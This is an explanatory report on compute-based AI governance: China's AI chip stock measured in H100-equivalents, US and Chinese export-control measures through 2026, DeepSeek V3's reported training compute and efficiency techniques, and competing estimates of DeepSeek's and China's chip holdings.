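# China's AI chip stock, training efficiency and compute-based governance

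## Chips, training compute and the rules built on them

Compute-based governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it runs on. It takes two main forms. Export controls limit which chips a country can buy, and the United States has applied them to AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Compute thresholds place legal duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, as the European Union's AI Act does above 10^25. Both treat hardware as a guide to what a developer can build. To judge whether they work, an analyst has to estimate how many AI chips China has and how much computation those chips can perform, then account for developers learning to get more from the same amount of computation.

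### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding grids of numbers, and an AI chip does this far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual point of reference, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks computing hardware, gives the H100's launch price as $34,000 and the power draw of a single chip at full load as around 1,000 watts, about the same as a microwave oven.

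A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, the number of these operations it can do per second. Export controls set limits on a chip's FLOP/s, and compute thresholds on a model's training compute.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so 1,000 of them could train this model in five weeks if every chip ran at its rated peak throughout, which never happens in practice.

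The rating of 1,979 trillion also applies only to 8-bit numbers. A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, and fewer digits mean a coarser number but quicker arithmetic. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI, so with 16-bit numbers the same 1,000 chips would need ten weeks. Developers have gradually found ways to work with coarser numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. (Some 8-bit operations use whole numbers and so are not strictly floating-point. Analysts generally count them anyway.)

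Chip speeds are comparable only at the same numerical precision. Huawei's Ascend 910B is commonly quoted at 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and Epoch AI doubles that figure for 8 bits. Comparing the Ascend's 16-bit figure with the H100's 8-bit figure would halve Huawei's apparent contribution.

### Adding up unlike chips

China's chips come from many makers and several generations, so a plain count of units means little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the world's AI chips, the conversion is:

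H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The peak is the "dense" rating, which does not assume the chip can skip zeros. If a chip does not support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how chip counts convert to H100e. US regulators score chips by "total processing performance", which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The H20 scores 2,368, which divided by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.15 of the H100's 1,979 trillion. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at 1,495,352. Multiplying that by the unrounded ratio gives about 224,000 H100e.

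It takes nearly seven H20s to equal one H100-equivalent (H100e). The H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and counts as one H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 116,423 H800s, which add more than half as many H100e to the total as all 1.5 million H20s. Because H100e measures only arithmetic speed, it understates how well the H20 runs finished models. IFP, a Washington think tank, rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at that task.

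### A country's stock, a company's fleet and a training run

A country's chip stock is every AI chip its organisations hold at a given date, including idle chips. A company's fleet is all the chips it can use. A training run occupies part of a fleet for weeks or months, while the company uses the rest to answer customers' queries, run experiments or power other products. A figure for one of these cannot be used in place of another, because a company with a large fleet may do a small training run, and a country with a large stock may have no single company with enough chips for a very large run.

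The company that owns a chip is also not always the one that uses it. Epoch AI assigns each chip to its owner, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic owned only a small part of the computing power they used. A cloud company may also own an enormous fleet of chips but do little training on it.

Estimates also differ in which chips they count as China's. Epoch AI counts chips sold to companies based in the People's Republic and leaves out smuggled ones. ChinaTalk adds smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Its central estimate is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval (the range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. More than a third of the chips in the central estimate are offshore, and any of those that Chinese companies rent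 rather than own are not strictly part of China's chip stock.

The choice affects international comparisons. ChinaTalk's total is about an eighth of the computing power that the leading chip designers have sold. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to trace where chips had ended up. Its *AI chips* page lists about 10% in China and 72% in the United States since 2022. The two estimates of China's share are closer than they look, because ChinaTalk assigns a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company to China, while a count by location assigns it to Malaysia.

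### The controls on chips for China

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules. Beijing has also restricted what Chinese companies buy.

| Date | Measure | Chips removed | Chips left open or newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US limits on speed combined with chip-to-chip bandwidth | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | US limits on speed, and on speed relative to chip area | A800, H800 | H20, AMD MI308X |
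| April 2025 | US licence requirement | H20, MI308X | |
| July 2025 | US reversal: licences to be granted | | H20, MI308X |
| January 2026 | US case-by-case review of licences | | H200, AMD MI325X and weaker chips |
| Until July 2026 | Pressure from Beijing against buying US chips | H200, in practice | Purchases that firms could show to be necessary |
| July–August 2026 | Import approvals from Beijing | | H200, in limited numbers |
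| November 2026 | US licence requirement for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Large blocks of rented US chips | Smaller rented amounts |

The 2022 controls applied to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower data exchange but almost unchanged arithmetic speed. Chinese buyers therefore lost almost no compute per chip when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

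A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that chips outside the original limits could be nearly as capable of training AI models. The rule dropped the bandwidth test and controlled any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, equal to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The A800, at 624 trillion, scores 4,992, just above the threshold, and the H800 scores almost 16,000. Because the score multiplies speed by the number of bits, quoting a different precision doesn't help a maker avoid the limit. The Ascend 910B, for example, scores 5,120 whether the calculation uses 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 640 trillion at 8 bits.

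BIS also added a test of "performance density", the score relative to the area of the chip. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the same power from a larger number of small chips. Exporters also had to notify the government before shipping chips in a lower tier to China. For chips of modest density, that tier began at a score of 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368.

The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025. By then Chinese companies had ordered some 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion, according to IFP, which argued that clusters of that size would break an existing ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it much the same thing. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Washington said three months after the block that it would approve licences for the H20 and AMD's equivalent.

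In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for a payment to the US government, which the law firm Pillsbury puts at 25%. The H200 has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had been expected to refuse export applications for such chips, but now review them case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 (about 1.3 times an H100) and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. A maker may ship China at most half as much of a product as it ships to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before export.

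Nvidia had permission to sell H200s to China, but in late February a US enforcement official told Congress that it had not sold any, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. Some of the resistance came from the Chinese side. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a government campaign, aimed at building up domestic suppliers, for companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

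Beijing partly relented that summer. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, with a possible ceiling below 200,000 for all companies together. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity and thought self-sufficiency remained the goal. In mid-July a US official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped a small number of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By late August ByteDance and Tencent had received some. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips but that most of these have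 to stay outside the mainland.

A ceiling of 200,000 chips is almost equal to 1.5 million H20s when both are measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Counting the chips as delivered when Washington approved them would have been wrong for most of 2026.

The newest American rule covers chips that never enter China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters have needed a licence to send certain controlled chips anywhere in the world since 19 November 2026. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. BIS also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers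 there would pass chips on.

### Why governments regulate through compute

The stated purpose of the American controls is military. BIS argued in 2023 that models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons design and speed up battlefield decisions. A government with that worry could in principle try to restrict data, software or finished models instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the case for restricting compute, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

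Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and electricity. At 1,000 watts each, 10,000 chips draw 10 megawatts, and the whole data centre uses roughly twice that. However, Ansari points out that a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for spotting training runs this way.

A buyer can be excluded because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory packaged beside the processor. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms can withhold chips from a country, though it cannot withhold a published algorithm. This leverage is large but incomplete, because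 Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 6% of the chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

A developer can calculate a planned model's training compute from its size and the amount of training text, but nobody can test what the model can do until it exists. A legal duty that depends on compute can therefore apply before training begins, when a regulator has the most options.

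The first of two assumptions behind all of this is that outsiders can count the chips, or at least that developers report their use honestly. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to check them. Checking is harder for China because some chips are smuggled and some of the hardware is abroad. ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten.

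The other assumption is that compute tracks capability. If developers learn to build an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the same stock of chips can do far more, and a fixed threshold no longer covers models as capable as those it once did. Doubts about both assumptions spread in the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models and reported that it had trained the first on a modest number of export-compliant chips.

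## What DeepSeek's training run said about China's chips

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the export controls, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 with further training to work through problems step by step before answering. Technology shares fell sharply within days of R1's release.

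Many people drew conclusions about China's chips from V3's low reported cost, but they disagreed. Some thought DeepSeek was hiding hardware, while others thought that weaker chips were good enough or that chip counts had stopped mattering.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the export-compliant chips that exchange data more slowly. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage of the run, a chip-hour being one chip working for an hour.

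| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total, widely quoted as the price of V3, is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental rate. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's launch price would have cost about $70 million. DeepSeek said the total excludes its earlier research and its trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data. The table also has no line for training the R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from during post-training.

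Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compare the $5.6 million to one item on a product's bill of materials. As an example of the other costs, they cite multi-head latent attention, a technique that sharply reduces the memory V3 needs while answering and that took a team several months to develop. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. These estimates are compatible with DeepSeek's figure because they cover its whole fleet of servers over their working life, while DeepSeek's figure covers two months' use of part of that fleet.

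In September 2025 DeepSeek also published a cost for R1, in the journal *Nature*. The training that R1 needed on top of V3 came to $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. That is 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took.

### Checking the arithmetic

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token therefore gives:

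6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2,664,000 chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which comes to 1,301 hours, or 54 days. This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days.

Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives an average speed of about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion, so the run's utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieved, was about 35%.

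That percentage is measured against the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. V3 did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation against that peak is only 17%. Because the run mixed the two formats, a fair figure lies somewhere in between. The rule of thumb also leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, so each chip did slightly more than 343 trillion operations a second.

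Even 35% would be unremarkable, so DeepSeek's chips did not have to perform unusually well to finish the declared work in the declared time. Huawei has reported 30% for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

DeepSeek published the finished model, so anyone can confirm how many parameters it has and how many it uses per token. The number of training tokens and the chip-hours are known only from DeepSeek's own report.

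### How V3 got by with slower links

Much of the saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 instead divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing component scores the experts and sends the token to the eight that score highest, while a shared expert processes every token.

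If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training it on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much as it did, and 2.7 years on the same cluster. This comparison overstates the real saving, because a model that used all its parameters would probably also have been more capable.

The design requires chips to exchange more data. DeepSeek spread the experts across 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to the chosen experts and back. Its engineers found that communication would take about as long as computation, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

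DeepSeek addressed this with a scheduling method called DualPipe. It feeds small batches of text into the cluster from both ends at once, so that a chip can compute on one batch while it sends and receives data for another. According to DeepSeek, nearly all communication took place during computation. Engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, which left 112 for computation.

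DeepSeek also planned how data moved between chips. Chips in the same server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, which was slowed down to make the H800 legal. Data travels between servers over a separate network, InfiniBand. On DeepSeek's cluster, NVLink carried 160 gigabytes per second and InfiniBand 50, so even the slowed link was more than three times as fast. DeepSeek allowed each token to visit at most four servers. The data crossed InfiniBand once for each server and then reached the experts over NVLink. With this routing, the bottleneck was InfiniBand, which an H100 cluster would also have had, so the H800's slower NVLink mattered much less.

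DeepSeek also used memory carefully enough to train V3 without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single matrix multiplications across chips. The chips must then constantly exchange results, so the technique normally depends on a fast NVLink connection.

Training with 8-bit numbers sped up the arithmetic and reduced the traffic between chips. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range. If one value in a large group is far bigger than the rest, scaling the group to fit it pushes the small values towards zero. DeepSeek scaled its numbers in small groups so that an outlier would affect only its own group.

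The engineers then found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up long series of 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%. They fixed it by moving the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of its level under 16-bit training.

Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American labs had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, but they credited DeepSeek with improvements those labs had not achieved. They expected Western companies to copy the improvements almost immediately.

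### Three conclusions from one surprise

V3 was better than many observers expected from 2,048 export-compliant chips. The possible explanations are easier to separate if capability is traced back to its sources. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year gives effective compute, so:

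effective compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation × gain in algorithmic efficiency

An observer who finds more capability than expected has to raise at least one term on the right. People raised different ones.

| Conclusion | Reasoning | Term that rises | Effect on the estimate of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | The model is too good for the declared hardware | Chips | The count goes up |
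| Usable chips | Hardware that looked crippled trained a strong model | Utilisation | The count stays the same, but more of it is useful for training |
| Better methods | DeepSeek needed fewer operations | Algorithmic efficiency | None, though each chip achieves more |

Good engineering and a secret fleet of chips are competing explanations for V3's surprising quality. The more of that quality DeepSeek's engineering explains, the weaker it is as evidence of hidden chips, and the stronger the case for the other two conclusions. A critic who cites V3 as proof both that DeepSeek lied about its hardware and that it needs very little hardware is counting the same evidence twice.

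The success of DualPipe and the routing scheme is the evidence that the H800 is usable. It gave analysts who had discounted the chip for its slow links reason to reduce that discount. The effect on estimates of China's computing power depends on how large the discount was. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 116,423 H800s. If each counts as half an H100, the total is about 58,000 H100e, and removing the discount would double it.

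The usual conversion to H100e never discounted chips for slow links. The US government had also stopped treating slow links as a safeguard when it banned the H800 in October 2023, a judgement that DeepSeek's V3 confirmed 14 months later.

The lesson also does not apply to every weaker chip. The H20's limitation is arithmetic speed, which no scheduling method can make up for. At the same utilisation, matching DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a different problem. Cunningham notes that it has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point format DeepSeek uses for training. DeepSeek has run finished models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit whole numbers.

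The evidence for better methods is the mixture of experts and a few smaller changes, such as training V3 to predict more than one token ahead so that it learns more from each passage. These would save operations on any chip. DeepSeek may also have saved operations through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Patel and colleagues believe that part of its training data came from OpenAI's models. Distillation transfers capability with less computation because another company has already done the computation to train the stronger model. To the extent that DeepSeek did this, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP understates the computation needed to produce the model.

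In testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen considered two claims that commentators had based on DeepSeek's efficiency. He saw some merit in parts of the claim that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the claim that high-performance AI does not require huge numbers of advanced American chips. An efficient final training run is weak evidence for the second claim because it doesn't show how many chips were used for research and for serving customers.

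### The 50,000-chip claims

The best-known version of the hidden-chips argument came from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In January 2025 he said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, according to Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. A fleet that size inside China would have meant large-scale evasion of the export controls.

Patel and colleagues gave the same number a few days later but described a different mix of chips. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with orders for many more H20s. They warned that this was not the same as having 50,000 H100s.

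Converting the mixture shows how large the difference is. If all the remaining 30,000 chips were H20s, they would add only about 4,500 H100e:

10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) ≈ 24,500 H100e

That is half of Wang's figure. The count excludes the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021, which predate the Hopper generation. They would add roughly 3,200 H100e.

The 10,000 H100s are the only part of the fleet SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek that the American rules would have kept out of China altogether. V3 provides no evidence of them, since its declared training run fits comfortably on 2,048 H800s. SemiAnalysis's more detailed analysis is in a separate product, its Accelerator Model, so readers of the article cannot check how the firm arrived at 10,000.

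V3's training run is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had, so Wang's number could be right even though the run doesn't support it. If 50,000 H100s had secretly trained V3 for the same 54 days at the same rate per chip, they would have processed about 360 trillion tokens, which is 24 times the declared amount and far more than any developer was known to use at the time.

There are better reasons to think that DeepSeek had more than 2,048 chips. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop a large model. For V3, that implies at least 14 million chip-hours, which would have kept 2,048 chips busy for more than nine months. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek could have done the same work in two months. DeepSeek also needed chips to serve its users, and Patel and colleagues mention job advertisements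 that offered staff unrestricted access to tens of thousands of chips. This suggests that DeepSeek had several times as many chips as the training cluster contained, but it could have had that many without buying any illegally.

SemiAnalysis had also taken the original R1 paper's omission of compute figures as a sign that DeepSeek had undisclosed chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of that compute at $294,000. This weakens the argument because, if the figure is accurate, the paper left out only a small amount of compute.

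DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the transcript puts DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reproduces the transcript on the Chinese business site Huxiu, warns that names and numbers may be wrong because software transcribed the recording and AI tidied the text. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but an institutional investor in the company vouched for its contents to reporters from the newspaper *National Business Daily*, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*.

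| Figure | Date | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's training cluster | late 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 2,000 |
| Wang's claim | January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | January 2025 | 50,000 mixed Hopper chips | 24,500 |
| Liang, in the leaked transcript | May 2026 | "H-series equivalents" | 20,000, if one equivalent is one H100 |

If Liang's account is right, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents at the start of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate for a year earlier, and even harder to reconcile with Wang's.

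Part of the gap may come from different definitions. SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and the transcript does not define an H-series equivalent. Liang also had reasons to give a low number, because he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek trailed its American rivals, and it would have been unwise to mention any H100s obtained in violation of American rules. SemiAnalysis's estimate may still be roughly right for the two companies together, but nobody has published the evidence needed to support Wang's.

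### Whether anyone revised a chip count

Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, had already offered the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips as a best guess in late 2024, before V3 came out. V3's quality therefore cannot have been the original reason for the figure, and the January estimate restated an existing view in more detail.

No analyst appears to have changed a published estimate of China's total chip stock because of V3 or R1. The national totals now in use postdate both models and start from sales, production and smuggling. Epoch AI, for example, bases its estimate of smuggled chips on indictments and investigative reporting. This is the right kind of evidence for hidden chips because it doesn't depend on how good Chinese models are.

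DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the run establishes only that China had at least that many. That is under 2% of the H800s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers bought legally. DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the same way if the true number had been ten times smaller or larger, so the run could hardly have corrected an estimate of the national total.

What people revised in early 2025 was the importance they attached to such counts.

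### The argument that V3 was on trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that V3's cost should not have surprised anyone. According to DatacenterDynamics, he argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality had long been falling about fourfold a year. A model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading American models of 2024, should therefore have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time V3 appeared. Amodei also considered V3 worse than those models, by enough to account for a further factor of about two in cost. Four times two is eight, so a cost about eight times lower would be "totally 'on trend'".

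The numbers are plausible as far as anyone can check them. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with Patel and colleagues' estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions. But that range is wide enough to fit many trends.

The factor of two is the most disputable step. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests. If so, the trend alone predicts that V3 would cost a quarter to a third as much to train as the American models, and V3 would be on trend only if those models had cost about $17 million to $22 million. Amodei was also judging a competitor's model while arguing for tighter export controls.

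Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without the discount for quality. They agreed that V3 beat GPT-4o but pointed out that GPT-4o was seven months older, and that training a model to a given level of capability normally gets cheaper over time. They thought costs could fall another fivefold by the end of 2025. They found it notable that DeepSeek was the first to reach this level of cost and capability.

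If Amodei was right, V3 still demonstrates better methods, but a careful analyst would already have expected them. An estimate of Chinese capability that included the trend needed little adjustment, while one that assumed a fixed amount of capability per chip was out of date before DeepSeek published anything. The trend also helps American companies, which can apply the same methods to more chips.

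Liang, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that a shortage of computing power kept the company from training larger models, 李 and 温 report. He said lower costs matter partly because they allow it to train a larger model on the same hardware. According to Liang, the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for China's largest. He estimated that training a model the size of the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research, and said DeepSeek could not afford that even if it spent 50 billion yuan.

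### DeepSeek's chips since V3

DeepSeek has moved steadily towards Huawei's hardware, though more clearly for running models than for training them. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. The following month, Liang and other technology executives met Xi Jinping. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi at the meeting that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chip production.

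DeepSeek's V4 preview, released in April 2026, was the first major test. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out that "training" covers very different jobs. Pre-training needs a great deal of arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. Much of post-training consists of having the model write many possible answers and scoring them, which is closer to ordinary use and easier to divide among separate groups of chips. Huawei did not specify in its announcement which stage its chips were used for.

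In the leaked transcript, Liang mentions an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equates to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham calculates that this many Huawei chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips and thinks it still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs. The clearest case of large-scale pre-training on Chinese chips comes from another company, Meituan, which reports using more than 50,000 of them for its LongCat 2.0 model.

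According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in June 2026, adjusting all of the model's parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team did this training on Chinese chips, but it started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in running models but are struggling with the more complex process of training them.

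At the end of September DeepSeek released versions of several of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including those for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei gains a leading developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek gains hardware it cannot buy elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

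V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, already runs on Ascend chips for paying customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the code for this in December. A model can be trained on different chips from the ones that serve it, and DeepSeek does not appear to have disclosed which chips trained V4.1.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, may remove the ambiguity. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to make the Ascend 950 the main chip for training V5, which would extend the partnership from running models to training them in full. Unlike the 910C, the 950 supports the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3. If DeepSeek publishes V5's token count and chip-hours, as it did for V3, outsiders can repeat the utilisation calculation for a Chinese chip.

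## Counting chips that China bought legally or made itself

The best evidence about China's chip stock covers chips that foreign companies sold to China legally and chips that Chinese companies designed. ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at about 460,000 H100e and domestic chips at about 904,000, together nearly half of its total of 2.8 million.

### From revenue to units

Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells in China, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI starts with revenue from "compute", the part of Nvidia's data-centre business that excludes networking equipment, and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, relying mainly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors about which products are selling. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of units sold.

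Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers, so an analyst can assign all of them to China. The H20 makes a good example. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from compute in the year to January 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 13% of that to the H20. In the next quarter, the last before Washington blocked the chip, H20 sales came to $4.6 billion. With Epoch AI's central prices of $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025:

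13% × $102.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1,090,000 chips

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

The sum is 1.49 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure, which is unsurprising because ChinaTalk took its import numbers from Epoch AI. Analysts cited by Reuters reached a similar figure for 2024, about a million H20s worth more than $12 billion.

Price is the least reliable input. Reported H20 prices in 2024 range from about $10,000 to $15,000, and Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. The same revenue could therefore represent between 1.24 million and 1.79 million chips. The difference of 550,000 H20s amounts to only about 82,000 H100e.

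The method's estimates also roughly match Nvidia's own shipment figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Estimates that aren't based on revenue can be much less accurate. Epoch AI first estimated, largely from evidence about data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million.

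### The legal total

| Chip | Maker | Units bought by China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 582 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold in the same form worldwide before the October 2022 controls, so the analyst has to guess China's share. The count may also miss some early purchases, because Epoch AI's Nvidia model starts in 2022, after High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s.

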